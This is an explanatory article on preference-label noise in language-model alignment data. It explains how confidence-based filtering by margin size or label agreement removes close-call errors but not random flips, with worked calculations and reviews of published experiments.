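# Which kinds of preference noise confidence-based filtering removes, and which it leaves

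## What is preference noise, and how does confidence-based filtering work?

A language model first learns to predict text. In a later stage of training, it learns from comparisons which answers people prefer. An annotator (a person or another language model) reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The prompt and the two responses form a preference pair, with the picked response labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Public collections hold tens or hundreds of thousands of such pairs. Training on human choices of this kind is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

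Some preference labels are wrong, and researchers call these wrong labels preference noise. A common remedy is confidence-based filtering, which gives every pair a confidence score and keeps only the pairs above a threshold for training. Whether this helps depends on how the wrong labels arose and on what the score measures.

### From a preference pair to a trained model

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, reprint a pair of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. A user who has been asking for date ideas says board games are a great one and asks whether there are any others. In the chosen response, the assistant claims to be an expert on board games and offers to design a custom game for the couple. The rejected response lists dancing, a trip to the beach, a long hike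 and cooking together. Yeh and colleagues consider this label a plain mistake. They concede that the user might have meant other board games, but the chosen response names none.

To learn from such labels, a training method has to connect them to numbers. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r, and the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between the scores:

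P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

A reward model is a language model that outputs such a score instead of text. Developers train it by minimizing the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs, which pushes chosen scores up and rejected scores down. The strength of the push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently assigns to the label, so a wrong label pushes hardest when the model already ranks the pair correctly. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the list of outings two points above the board-game answer. The mistaken label then has a p of 12% and pushes with a weight of 0.88, while the correct label would have pushed with a weight of 0.12.

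The finished reward model grades new responses while a reinforcement-learning algorithm tunes the language model towards higher grades. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. It uses the same loss, as Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, explain, but with an implicit reward that comes from the language model itself:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

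Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability given by a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, and β is a constant. A response scores high if training has made it more probable. DPO therefore trains the language model directly on every label, including the wrong ones. It also gives every response in the dataset a score, which a filter can use.

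### What makes a label wrong

A preference label counts as noise when it disagrees with a chosen reference, and the noise rate is the share of pairs whose labels disagree. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) use a gold reward model as the reference, which is a large reward model whose scores they treat as the truth. Other researchers ask experts or a stronger language model to label the pairs again, and use those labels as the reference.

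All of these references are open to dispute, because people who know the subject disagree too. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 comparisons, and pairs of experts agreed on 71.4% of them on average. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. Yeh and colleagues had three members of their own laboratory relabel 160 pairs from HH-RLHF and got a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They attributed 37% of the low-agreement cases to different thresholds for the same criterion, 29% to the use of different criteria, 28% to matters of taste, and 2% to plain mislabelling.

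In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that annotators always have a real preference that their labels could misreport. They draw on sixty years of behavioural research, in which people with no opinion give one when a survey asks, and others form a preference on the spot from whatever the question makes salient. Annotators can also answer consistently and still disagree, because one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that these problems mostly don't affect choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse response. The form of the question also matters. According to *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), 60% of the feedback it examined can yield contradictory preferences depending on whether annotators rate or rank responses.

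Most work gets around this difficulty by assuming that a true preference exists. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes a hidden true preference for every pair and treats the annotators' votes as imperfect readings of it. The paper describes this as a statistical device and does not insist on a single correct answer. The assumption does no harm for the date-night pair. But for two decent lists of things to do in San Diego, a "wrong" label means little more than that the annotator disagrees with the reference, and a filter that removes such pairs may be removing legitimate differences in taste.

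### How many labels are wrong

The usual estimate of preference noise, 20 to 40%, comes from studies of 2023 and 2024 that Gao and colleagues gathered. Newer estimates vary more widely, partly because they check labels against different references. For the HH-RLHF dataset, Yeh and colleagues used a majority vote of their three researchers. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google, used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge pairs from the dataset's test portion. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a software library that flags a label when a classifier confidently predicts a different one.

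| Source | Published | Labels checked | Reference | Labels in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, compilation | 2023–24 | Crowd workers | Each study's own | 19–37% |
| Gao and colleagues, compilation | 2023–24 | Language-model judges | Each study's own | 15–41% |
| Yeh and colleagues | 2024 | HH-RLHF, 160 pairs | Three researchers | 25% |
| Song and colleagues | 2026 | HH-RLHF, random test pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.4% |
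| Pan and colleagues | 2026 | HH-RLHF | Cleanlab | 39.0% |
| Pan and colleagues | 2026 | SHP (human labels) | Cleanlab | 47.8% |
| Pan and colleagues | 2026 | UltraFeedback (language-model labels) | Cleanlab | 6.1% |
| Pan and colleagues | 2026 | HelpSteer (human labels) | Cleanlab | 3.6% |
| Pan and colleagues | 2026 | PKU-SafeRLHF (mixed labels) | Cleanlab | 1.4% |

All three figures for HH-RLHF have limitations. The 25% comes from a sample of 160 pairs, which gives a range of about 18 to 32%. The researchers judged both responses bad in a further 25% of pairs, but the original annotators did not have that option and had to pick one, more or less arbitrarily. In the Google audit, any two AI judges agreed on only 60 to 68% of pairs, so a different judge might have given a different rate. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in a dataset of 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that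 their classifier processed responses one at a time. Whether a response won depends on the other response in its pair, so a classifier given only one of them will mispredict some labels for that reason alone.

The low figures are no more reliable. A classifier trained on a dataset's labels also learns their consistent errors, so it will not flag them. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, so its 6% may mean that the model was accurate or only that it was consistent. High agreement can also result from selection. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 after removing outlier annotations and the samples with the most disagreement. The old range still fits HH-RLHF. More carefully curated datasets probably have fewer wrong labels, but Cleanlab flags are weak evidence of how many fewer.

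The rate at which annotators disagree differs from the rate at which they mislabel pairs. If two experts each err on a share e of pairs, independently of one another, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 71.4% then corresponds to an e of about 17%, and a majority vote of three such experts would be wrong on only 8% of pairs. These estimates depend on the errors being independent. Annotators who make the same mistakes agree more often, but their labels are no more accurate.

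### Four patterns of error

The same filter can have opposite effects on two datasets with the same noise rate, because their wrong labels are on different kinds of pairs.

Random flips affect every pair with the same probability, whatever the prompt or the responses. They happen when an annotator selects the wrong response by accident, and experimenters also add them deliberately. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair independently, with a probability between 0 and 30%.

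Close-call errors are most frequent where the two responses are nearly equal in quality. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a user who wants more things to do in San Diego. One response suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the other suggests shops and craft beer. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry odds, they pick the worse response with probability σ(−d), where d is the true difference in score. This probability is 45% for a difference of 0.2 and 5% for a difference of 3. Gao and colleagues use this rule, with a constant to tune the noise rate, for one of the three kinds of noise they compare. Datasets often don't show which pairs were close, and Huang and colleagues point out that standard training treats a 3–2 vote exactly like a 5–0 vote.

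A shared bias is a tendency of many annotators to prefer some feature, such as flattery or a firm tone, regardless of quality. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and found that assertiveness skewed how many factual errors annotators perceived. Annotators with this bias may choose a confident wrong answer over a hedged right one. Song and colleagues found invented citations and wrong calendar dates in responses that had received full marks for helpfulness in another dataset, HelpSteer2. They suspect that raters gave these scores because of fluent prose and tidy formatting. The standard approach, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes, treats disagreement as noise around one fixed preference that averages out with enough labels, but averaging does not remove an error that all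 the annotators make.

Length-related errors are wrong labels that annotators give because one response is longer. Longer answers look more helpful, according to the textbook chapter on preference data in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For example, an annotator might choose a five-paragraph response with a mistake in the third paragraph over a correct one-sentence answer. Pan and colleagues mention that language-model judges also favor verbose but incorrect outputs. Xu and colleagues consider a different effect of length. Long responses are tiring to read, so annotators may make more mistakes on them, favoring either the longer or the shorter response.

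A preference for longer responses that many annotators share is, strictly, a shared bias. It deserves separate treatment because length is easier to measure than flattery, since anyone can count words. The patterns also overlap because mild biases mostly change the results of close comparisons. If a bias adds half a point to the worse response's score, it reverses the comparison only when the better response leads by less than half a point.

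### The filter, step by step

A scorer, such as a reward model, scores both responses in a pair, and the sigmoid of the difference between the scores is the confidence. Whoever runs the filter picks a threshold, such as 0.8 (a score difference of 1.39), drops every pair below it and trains on the rest. Gao and colleagues do not replace the dropped pairs, since collecting new ones can be prohibitively expensive. Some filters instead remove a fixed share of the pairs. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods, one of which removes the lowest-scoring 10, 20, 30 or 40% of pairs. A variant keeps those pairs but flips their labels.

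"Confidence" can mean two different quantities. Suppose the scorer gives the board-game answer in the date-night pair 0.5 and the list of outings 2.5. The margin size is the absolute difference between the scores, regardless of which response is labelled "chosen". Here it is 2.0, which gives a confidence of 0.88. The label agreement is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, here 0.5 − 2.5 = −2.0, which gives a confidence of 0.12. At a threshold of 0.8, a filter on margin size keeps this mislabelled pair, but a filter on label agreement drops it. If the original annotator had picked the list of outings, both quantities would be +2.0 and both filters would keep the pair.

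Published descriptions do not always make clear whether a filter uses margin size or label agreement. Gao and colleagues describe their formula as the confidence that one response beats the other, and add that a threshold of 0.5 removes nothing. That fits margin size, because filtering by label agreement at 0.5 would drop every pair whose label the scorer contradicts. The quota method in Yeh and Li's benchmark uses label agreement, while Xu and colleagues use the absolute margin as one of several features to estimate the chance that a pair's label is flipped.

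The scores themselves come from four kinds of scorer:

- A separate reward model is the simplest. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues it is the gold reward model itself, an advantage that nobody has in practice.
- Several reward models can pool their scores. Yeh and Li average eight that they trained on the dataset under inspection, each from a different random seed. They also let six public reward models vote on whether the rejected response was better, and act either on a majority or only on a unanimous vote.
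- The model in training supplies scores through DPO's implicit reward. These change as training goes on. Xu and colleagues note that neural networks pick up general patterns first and fit the noisy examples later, so the scores are most useful in between.
- A language-model judge can grade both responses on request. Yeh and Li used GPT-4o and showed it the responses in random order, because such judges are sensitive to position. Song and colleagues warn that they often have biases towards length and formatting as well.

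Any of these scorers may repeat the annotators' mistakes. Pan and colleagues explain why this happens in a reward model trained on noisy labels. If the label on an example is wrong with probability ρ, the expected training loss is (1 − ρ) times the loss on the right label plus ρ times the loss on the wrong one. Where ρ is high, the wrong label dominates and the model learns it. The model then gives the wrong label high confidence, so a filter that relies on the model will keep it.

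### When filtering cleans the data

Take N pairs with a noise rate of n, so that nN labels are wrong and (1 − n)N are right. Let Kw be the keep rate of the wrong labels, meaning the share of them that passes the filter, and Kr the keep rate of the right ones. After filtering, n·Kw·N wrong labels and (1 − n)·Kr·N right labels remain. The new noise rate is the wrong ones divided by the total:

noise rate after filtering = n·Kw / (n·Kw + (1 − n)·Kr)

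The ratio of wrong labels to right ones is n / (1 − n) before filtering, and filtering multiplies it by Kw/Kr. The filter therefore lowers the noise rate only if Kw is less than Kr. If the two are equal, the dataset shrinks but the noise rate stays the same. If Kw is greater, the noise rate rises.

If 20% of 10,000 pairs are mislabeled (n = 0.2), a filter that keeps half of the wrong labels (Kw = 0.5) and 80% of the right ones (Kr = 0.8) leaves 1,000 wrong labels and 6,400 right ones. The noise rate falls from 20% to 1,000 / 7,400, or 13.5%. To halve the noise rate to 10%, the filter would have to keep wrong labels at four ninths the rate of right ones. If the two keep rates were swapped, the noise rate would rise to 28.6%. Measuring Kw and Kr requires knowing which labels are wrong, so in many experiments researchers add the errors themselves.

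In the worked example, the filter also discarded 2,600 pairs, 1,600 of which had correct labels. Filtering shrinks the dataset, so it does not always improve the model; Gao and colleagues found that performance fell at very strict thresholds for this reason. A filter on margin size discards close comparisons, so the model can't learn fine distinctions from them. Filtering may also remove all prompts of a rare kind, and Song and colleagues exempt such prompts from deletion in their own cleaning method. Testing whether a filter helped requires training one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, then comparing their responses. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to that of a comparison model.

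## Does filtering help when wrong labels fall on close calls?

Filtering helps when wrong labels fall on close calls, provided the scorer ranks responses accurately. The best evidence is an experiment that Gao and colleagues ran at Google and published in April 2024. The same filter helped with errors on close calls but not with random flips, which left open how much a filter's success depends on the pattern of error. Later work with larger models and less accurate scorers also supports dropping close calls, but the label errors in that work are harder to identify.

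### Adding errors to known labels

Gao and colleagues used two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and giving helpful replies in a conversation (Anthropic-Helpful, part of HH-RLHF). For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model on the human labels. They wanted to improve T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model they had already fine-tuned on example answers. T5-Large generated eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs. The gold reward model determined which response in a pair counted as better, so any label that contradicted it was wrong by definition.

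They then labeled the pairs with a noise rate between 5% and 50% and trained T5-Large on them with DPO. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the gold reward model scored the trained model's response above one from T5-Large before DPO. They repeated each run five to ten times with different random seeds.

The wrong labels came from one of three sources. Random noise flips every label with the same probability n. Stochastic noise follows the Bradley-Terry odds and stands for a person who can't reliably tell similar responses apart. Its temperature γ makes the choices more erratic as it rises. Gaussian noise stands for an inaccurate reward model. It adds a random error with standard deviation δ to each gold score and labels the response with the higher altered score as chosen. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of √2·δ, and the label is wrong when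 this difference outweighs the true one. For a pair with margin size m, measured by the gold scores, the probability of a wrong label is:

random: n

stochastic: σ(−m/γ)

Gaussian: Φ(−m/(√2·δ))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. To reach a target noise rate, the researchers raised γ or δ in steps of 0.01 until a sample of 1,000 examples had the right share of errors. For 20% noise on TL;DR they arrived at γ = 0.9 and δ = 1.55. With those settings, the formulas give these error rates:

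| Margin size m | Confidence σ(m) | Random | Stochastic | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 20% | 36% | 41% |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 20% | 18% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 20% | 3% | 9% |

A filter with a threshold of 0.8 drops every pair above the third row. Under stochastic or Gaussian noise, those pairs have the most errors, while under random noise they have no more than the rest.

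In every row of the table, the Gaussian error rate is at least as high as the stochastic one, so the two can't both average 20% over the same pairs. In the published settings for noise rates from 5% to 45%, δ is 1.6 to 1.8 times γ on both tasks. At about that ratio, a normal curve with standard deviation δ almost coincides with the stochastic curve. The most likely explanation is that the experiment added noise with a standard deviation of δ, instead of √2·δ, to the difference between the scores. The Gaussian column would then be 50, 37, 18 and 3%, nearly the same as the stochastic one. If so, two of the experiment's three noise types produced almost the same pattern of errors, and the filter's success with both is closer to one finding than two.

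### How much harm the errors did

Gao and colleagues found that, at equal noise rates, the three sources of noise did not differ significantly in how much harm they did. Below 30% noise, raising the share of wrong labels by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate stayed above half, but training on completely random labels made the model worse than it was before training.

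Close-call errors and random flips could do similar harm, even though close-call errors only swap two responses of similar quality, while a random flip can teach the model to prefer a terrible response to a good one. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives what a reward model learns from random flips when it fits the noisy labels perfectly. If 20% of labels are flipped and the better response should otherwise always win, the model gives that response an 80% probability of winning. This caps its lead at 1.39 points, however much better it is, but preserves the ranking. Stochastic noise has a comparable effect. The Bradley-Terry loss assumes labels of exactly this kind, so with unlimited data a reward model would recover the gold scores divided by γ, which also preserves the ranking. Clean labels set no limit on the lead,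 so both kinds of noise mainly weaken the push towards better responses. With limited data, chance errors add to the damage.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) studied random and stochastic noise in a model ten times the size, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on statements that express or reject some attitude, such as a desire to remove safety precautions, and measured how often it ranked new examples correctly. In their theory, the two kinds of noise have almost the same effect at the same noise rate. As the noise rate approached 50%, accuracy fell slowly at first and then almost linearly towards 50%.

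The noise rate at which accuracy began to fall depended on the data. The average internal representations of the two sides were 5.1 units apart for the safety-precautions statements and 18.3 for another attitude, and accuracy on the better-separated statements held up to higher noise rates. Among models, an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had the widest separation and withstood noise best, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worst on both. The noise rate at which labels become harmful in T5-Large therefore doesn't necessarily apply to other models.

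The decline appears much gentler on conversations in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), where DPO's win rate on Anthropic's HH data fell from 84.5% with no added flips to 81.8% at a flip rate of 20% and 79.6% at 40%, averaged over ten seeds. But the dataset already contained wrong labels. If 25% of the original labels were wrong, the experiment covered only error rates from 25% to 45%, because flipping 40% of all labels at random corrects some mistakes while adding others.

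Gao and colleagues first tried two standard defenses against overfitting. They raised β in the DPO loss, which holds the trained model closer to its starting point. This generally failed to offset the noise and in some cases lowered the win rate, for example with random and stochastic noise on TL;DR. They also raised the dropout rate, which randomly switches off more of the network at each training step, and this did significant harm.

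### What filtering at 0.8 achieved

With a confidence threshold of 0.8, filtering significantly improved the win rate for stochastic and Gaussian noise on both tasks and at every noise rate, even though it dropped more than half of the pairs. It did not improve the win rate for random noise. A threshold of 0.99 hurt performance for all three kinds of noise because it left too little data.

The published settings allow a rough estimate of how much cleaner the data became. Because the same model wrote both responses in each pair, the score differences should spread evenly around zero. If they follow a bell curve, the γ values for TL;DR imply a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A threshold of 0.8 would then drop about half of the pairs, which roughly agrees with the reported loss of more than half. With 20% stochastic noise, it would keep about 19% of the wrong labels and 60% of the right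 ones, lowering the noise rate to about 7%. A threshold of 0.99, which requires a score difference of 4.6 points, would keep only about 3% of the pairs.

The model improved even though, by the same estimate, two thirds of the pairs the filter dropped had correct labels.

The runs with random noise also serve as a control. Random flips don't depend on the scores, so a filter on margin size removes the same pairs as it does under stochastic noise. The model trains on the same number of pairs, with the same large margins, but filtering leaves the noise rate unchanged. These runs didn't improve, as they should have if large margins alone made better training data, so the improvement under stochastic and Gaussian noise must have come largely from removing wrong labels.

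### Which score the filter must have used

Gao and colleagues write the confidence as σ(r*(y_w) − r*(y_l)), where r* is the gold score. This measures label agreement if y_w is the response marked as chosen in the noisy data, or margin size if y_w is the response with the higher gold score. The paper doesn't distinguish between the two, so reading confidence as margin size is an inference from the results, which fit only that reading.

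Two results suggest that the filter used margin size rather than label agreement. A threshold of 0.5 removed nothing, and the noise rate under random flips stayed the same at every threshold, which is stronger evidence. A filter on label agreement would have dropped every wrongly labeled pair from all three sources, even at 0.5, because the scorer was the gold reward model, which also defined which labels were wrong. For example, if 2,000 of 10,000 TL;DR pairs are flipped, then on the estimate above, a margin-size filter at 0.8 keeps about half of the flipped pairs and half of the others, so the noise rate stays at 20%. A label-agreement filter would remove all 2,000 flipped pairs.

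Gao and colleagues say filtering fails on random noise because the flips don't depend on the prompt or the responses. This explains why margin size can't identify the flips, but it doesn't apply to a score that uses the label. Their result therefore leaves open whether filtering by label agreement can remove random flips.

### Advantages that a real filter lacks

In this experiment the gold reward model decided which labels were right, supplied the filter's confidence and judged the final win rate. Stochastic and Gaussian noise also take their error rates from the gold margins. When errors become rarer as the margin grows, dropping the pairs with the smallest margins must lower the noise rate, which we can know without training a model. The training runs showed that, with the best possible scorer, cleaner labels made up for the lost pairs.

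A real scorer also makes errors, and these are most likely to reverse a ranking when the true margin is small. If its error on the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of one point, it misranks a pair with a true margin of 0.2 about 42% of the time, but a pair with a margin of 3 only about once in 700. Misranking close pairs does little harm if the filter removes pairs with small margins, because it would drop most of them whichever response ranked higher. The scorer does more harm when it mistakenly gives a close pair a large margin, so the filter keeps it, or a clear pair a small margin, so the filter drops it.

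The experiment also used one small model and one training method, with one source of noise at a time. Gao and colleagues expected the results to hold for other methods and other Transformer models, but acknowledged that this still needed testing.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) assumes that real annotators err more often on close calls, but does not measure whether they do. It describes margin-dependent flips as more realistic than uniform ones because annotators are more likely to disagree on ambiguous pairs. It applies these flips to comparisons between preference pairs, in which annotators judge which of two pairs shows the stronger preference.

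### Results with an imperfect scorer

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) came closest to a replication on larger models in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained a reward model on the HH-RLHF labels, mistakes included, and used it to measure the size of each training pair's margin. They kept between 40% and 90% of the pairs, starting with the largest margins, and trained a new reward model on each subset. They then used these reward models to tune three language models by reinforcement learning. Separately, they tested the same filtering with DPO, using its implicit reward as the score. For comparison, they trained on random subsets of the same sizes. GPT-4 compared the tuned models' responses with the chosen responses in the dataset's test set.

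| Language model and method | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, reward model | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B, reward model | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B, reward model | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

The win rates for the filtered subsets are somewhat inflated, because Lin and colleagues picked the best subset size by its result on the test prompts. They did the same for the random subsets, so comparing filtered with random subsets is fairer, and filtering leads by 6 to 11 points in all four cases. Chance still affects the results, since a random subset for Mistral-7B beat the full dataset by more than four points although it contained nothing that the full dataset lacked. But chance would have to produce a lead for filtering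 in all four cases to explain the whole pattern.

A check on the labels suggests that the filter removed wrong ones. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs twelve times each and sorted the pairs into five equal groups by margin size. The dataset's labels matched GPT-4's choice 83% of the time in the group with the largest margins, but less than half of the time in the group with the smallest. GPT-4 was also less consistent on the smallest-margin pairs, giving the same verdict all twelve times for fewer than 40% of them, compared with more than half in the largest-margin group. Stochastic noise would produce this pattern, which appeared here with ordinary labels and an ordinary reward model. When the researchers reversed the filter and trained reward models on the pairs with the smallest margins, the models' accuracy dropped below 50%.

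GPT-4 provided both the reference for the labels and the final win rates, so the evaluation would not have detected any bias GPT-4 shared with the annotators. HH-RLHF also contains several kinds of errors, so the improvement can't be attributed to close calls alone. The results do show that a margin-size filter can work when its scorer is trained on the same noisy labels.

Lin and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for preferring large margins, but it is weaker than their experiment. Standard training treats a label as certain, although at margin m an annotator would choose the better response only with probability p = σ(m). They compare the standard loss with one that weights both possible labels by their probabilities. For a single pair, the squared gap between the two losses is (1 − p)²·m². This gap shrinks for large margins, but it is also zero at m = 0 and peaks at a margin of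 about 1.3. For individual pairs, the formula therefore gives no reason to drop the very closest calls, and the case for dropping them rests on the unreliable labels that GPT-4 exposed.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found in simulations that ambiguous or inconsistent labels made the learned reward functions worse, and it raises the possibility of filtering out such pairs. This is a reason to try filtering, but it doesn't show how many pairs to remove.

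### Where to set the threshold

Gao's threshold of 0.8 applies only to the scale of one gold reward model. Doubling all the scores would leave every ranking unchanged but turn a confidence of 0.8 into 0.94. A cutoff defined as a share of the data is easier to transfer between scorers. Lin and colleagues found that the best share to keep for HH-RLHF was 50 to 60%, although their 3-billion-parameter model did best with 40%. They suspect that keeping less than that range hurts performance because the remaining pairs teach an overly simple preference.

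*Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) found the same trade-off with a different kind of confidence. A model answered each unlabeled question seven times, and its confidence was the share of answers that matched the most common one. The researchers built DPO pairs only from questions above a confidence threshold. Accuracy was higher at a threshold of 0.7 than at 0.8, because 0.8 left too few examples, and it fell at 0.3 because unreliable examples were included. The best threshold for this imperfect scorer was therefore somewhere in the middle, but the labels were the model's own guesses, so the result is only weak evidence about human annotators.

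A strict threshold can also change what kind of data remains. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) varied the minimum gap between the rubric scores of two responses. As the minimum rose from one point to five, the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, and more of the chosen responses came from a teacher model. Because the source of the chosen responses changed along with the margin, results at a very strict threshold are hard to attribute to label quality. The sweep also had no unfiltered run, so it can't show whether filtering helped at all.

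### Dropping close calls or keeping them

Filtering gives up on close pairs altogether, and an obvious alternative would be to find the wrong labels among them and correct those. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on how well this can work. They assume that an annotator first chooses by the Bradley-Terry odds and that something may then reverse the label. Even someone who knows the true scores, and who considers a reversal as likely as not, will misjudge whether it happened with a probability of at least:

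1 / (1 + e^m)

In a close pair, a careful annotator will often pick the lower-scored response, so a label that contradicts the scores is weak evidence of an error. The chance of such a pick is 38% at a margin of 0.5, not far from the 50% expected from guessing, and falls to 20% at a margin of 1.39 and 5% at a margin of 3. Finding every reversed label in a dataset of N pairs takes margins of roughly ln N, or about 9 points for 10,000 pairs. In Gao's experiment, a contradiction did prove an error, but only because the gold reward model defined the correct label.

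More labels per pair would help, but collecting them takes far more work than dropping the pair. Lin and colleagues calculate that it takes 97 annotations of the same pair to estimate, to within ten percentage points and with 95% confidence, how often annotators prefer one of two evenly matched responses. At 75% confidence, it still takes 34.

Some researchers prefer to keep close pairs but reduce their influence. *PLC-DPO* criticizes filtering for wasting usable data. Its method estimates during training whether each label is right, flipped or effectively a tie. If a tie seems likely, an extra term in the loss discourages a large gap between the two responses. This teaches the model that neither response deserves a strong preference, which deleting the pair can't do. Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, the method won 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on average,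 against 55.5% for the next-best method. That average also reflects how the method handles flipped labels, so it doesn't isolate the effect of how it treats ties.

The corrected loss of Wang and colleagues goes further in the opposite direction from a margin filter. It nearly ignores labels that the model strongly contradicts and gives the most weight to pairs that the model scores almost equally. For an assumed noise rate of 20%, the weight peaks where the chosen response scores 0.7 points below the rejected one. The derivation assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair, which would make a close pair's label as reliable as any other. If errors are concentrated on close calls, the loss gives the most weight to the least reliable labels.

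Xu and colleagues question whether close-call errors are noise. They treat the Bradley-Terry odds as describing how people normally choose, and use "noise" only for what distraction or tampering adds afterwards. On that view, a 55–45 split between two decent summaries is accurate information about how people judge them. A developer who only wants the model to avoid clearly worse responses can still drop such pairs without losing much useful information.

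## Can random flips be filtered out?

A filter can remove random flips if it scores pairs by label agreement. Gao's filter failed on them because it apparently used margin size, which does not depend on the label.

### What an independent scorer can remove

Suppose a scorer ranks a share a of the pairs correctly, and its mistakes have nothing to do with which labels were flipped. The filter keeps a pair only if the scorer agrees with the label. A right label passes when the scorer is right, so Kr = a. A wrong label passes only when the scorer is wrong too, so Kw = 1 − a. With a share n of the labels flipped, this gives:

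noise rate after filtering = n(1 − a) / (n(1 − a) + (1 − n)a)

For n = 20%:

| Scorer's accuracy a | Pairs kept | Noise rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 50% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 56% | 14.3% |
| 0.75 | 65% | 7.7% |
| 0.9 | 74% | 2.7% |

Filtering with any scorer that beats chance makes the data cleaner, but a mediocre scorer also discards many correctly labeled pairs. At an accuracy of a = 0.75, the filter drops 35 of every 100 pairs, 20 of which had the right label. Reversing these labels instead of dropping the pairs would correct 15 errors and create 20 new ones. After reversal, every label matches the scorer's ranking, so the noise rate is 1 − a, whatever it was before. Reversing labels therefore reduces noise only if the scorer is more accurate than the annotators.

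### Where the scorer goes wrong

Real scorers make most of their mistakes on close calls. Suppose a scorer is right on 95% of clear pairs and 55% of close ones, and the dataset contains equal numbers of both. Its average accuracy is still 0.75, and with 20% random flips the filter still lowers the noise rate to 7.7%. But the remaining errors are very unevenly spread, at 1.3% of the clear pairs and 17% of the close ones. If the scorer's margin size shows which pairs are clear, the filter can act on those alone:

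| Rule | Pairs kept | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop every pair whose label the scorer contradicts | 65% | 7.7% |
| Drop such pairs only if they are clear | 88.5% | 11.9% |
| Reverse every label the scorer contradicts | 100% | 25% |
| Reverse such labels only in clear pairs | 100% | 12.5% |

The filter removes less noise if the scorer and the annotators are both unreliable on close pairs. If the 20% of labels that are wrong were all on close pairs, dropping every pair where the scorer contradicts the label would leave a noise rate of 12.3% instead of 7.7%.

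A scorer trained on the noisy labels may also have memorized them. Suppose the scorer with 75% accuracy has memorized half of the labels and repeats them, right or wrong. The filter then keeps 62.5% of the wrong labels and 87.5% of the right ones, so the noise rate only falls to 15.2%. If the scorer has memorized all of the labels, it agrees with every one and the filter removes nothing.

### Why flips are easiest to detect early

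At the start of training, correct labels outweigh flipped ones because there are more of them. Suppose the same quality makes one response better in each of 100 similar pairs, and 20 of the pairs have flipped labels. An untrained model gives every label a probability of 50%, so each label has a weight of 0.5 in training. The 80 correct labels have a total weight of 40, while the 20 flipped ones have a total weight of 10 in the opposite direction, so the model learns to prefer the better response.

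The two sides balance at the 80% probability that Wang and colleagues derived for this flip rate, where each side has a total weight of 16. At this point, the flipped labels stand out because their loss is 1.61, compared with 0.22 for the right ones. The model can reduce its loss further only by memorizing details that distinguish individual pairs, such as an unusual phrase in one response. This memorization closes the gap between the losses.

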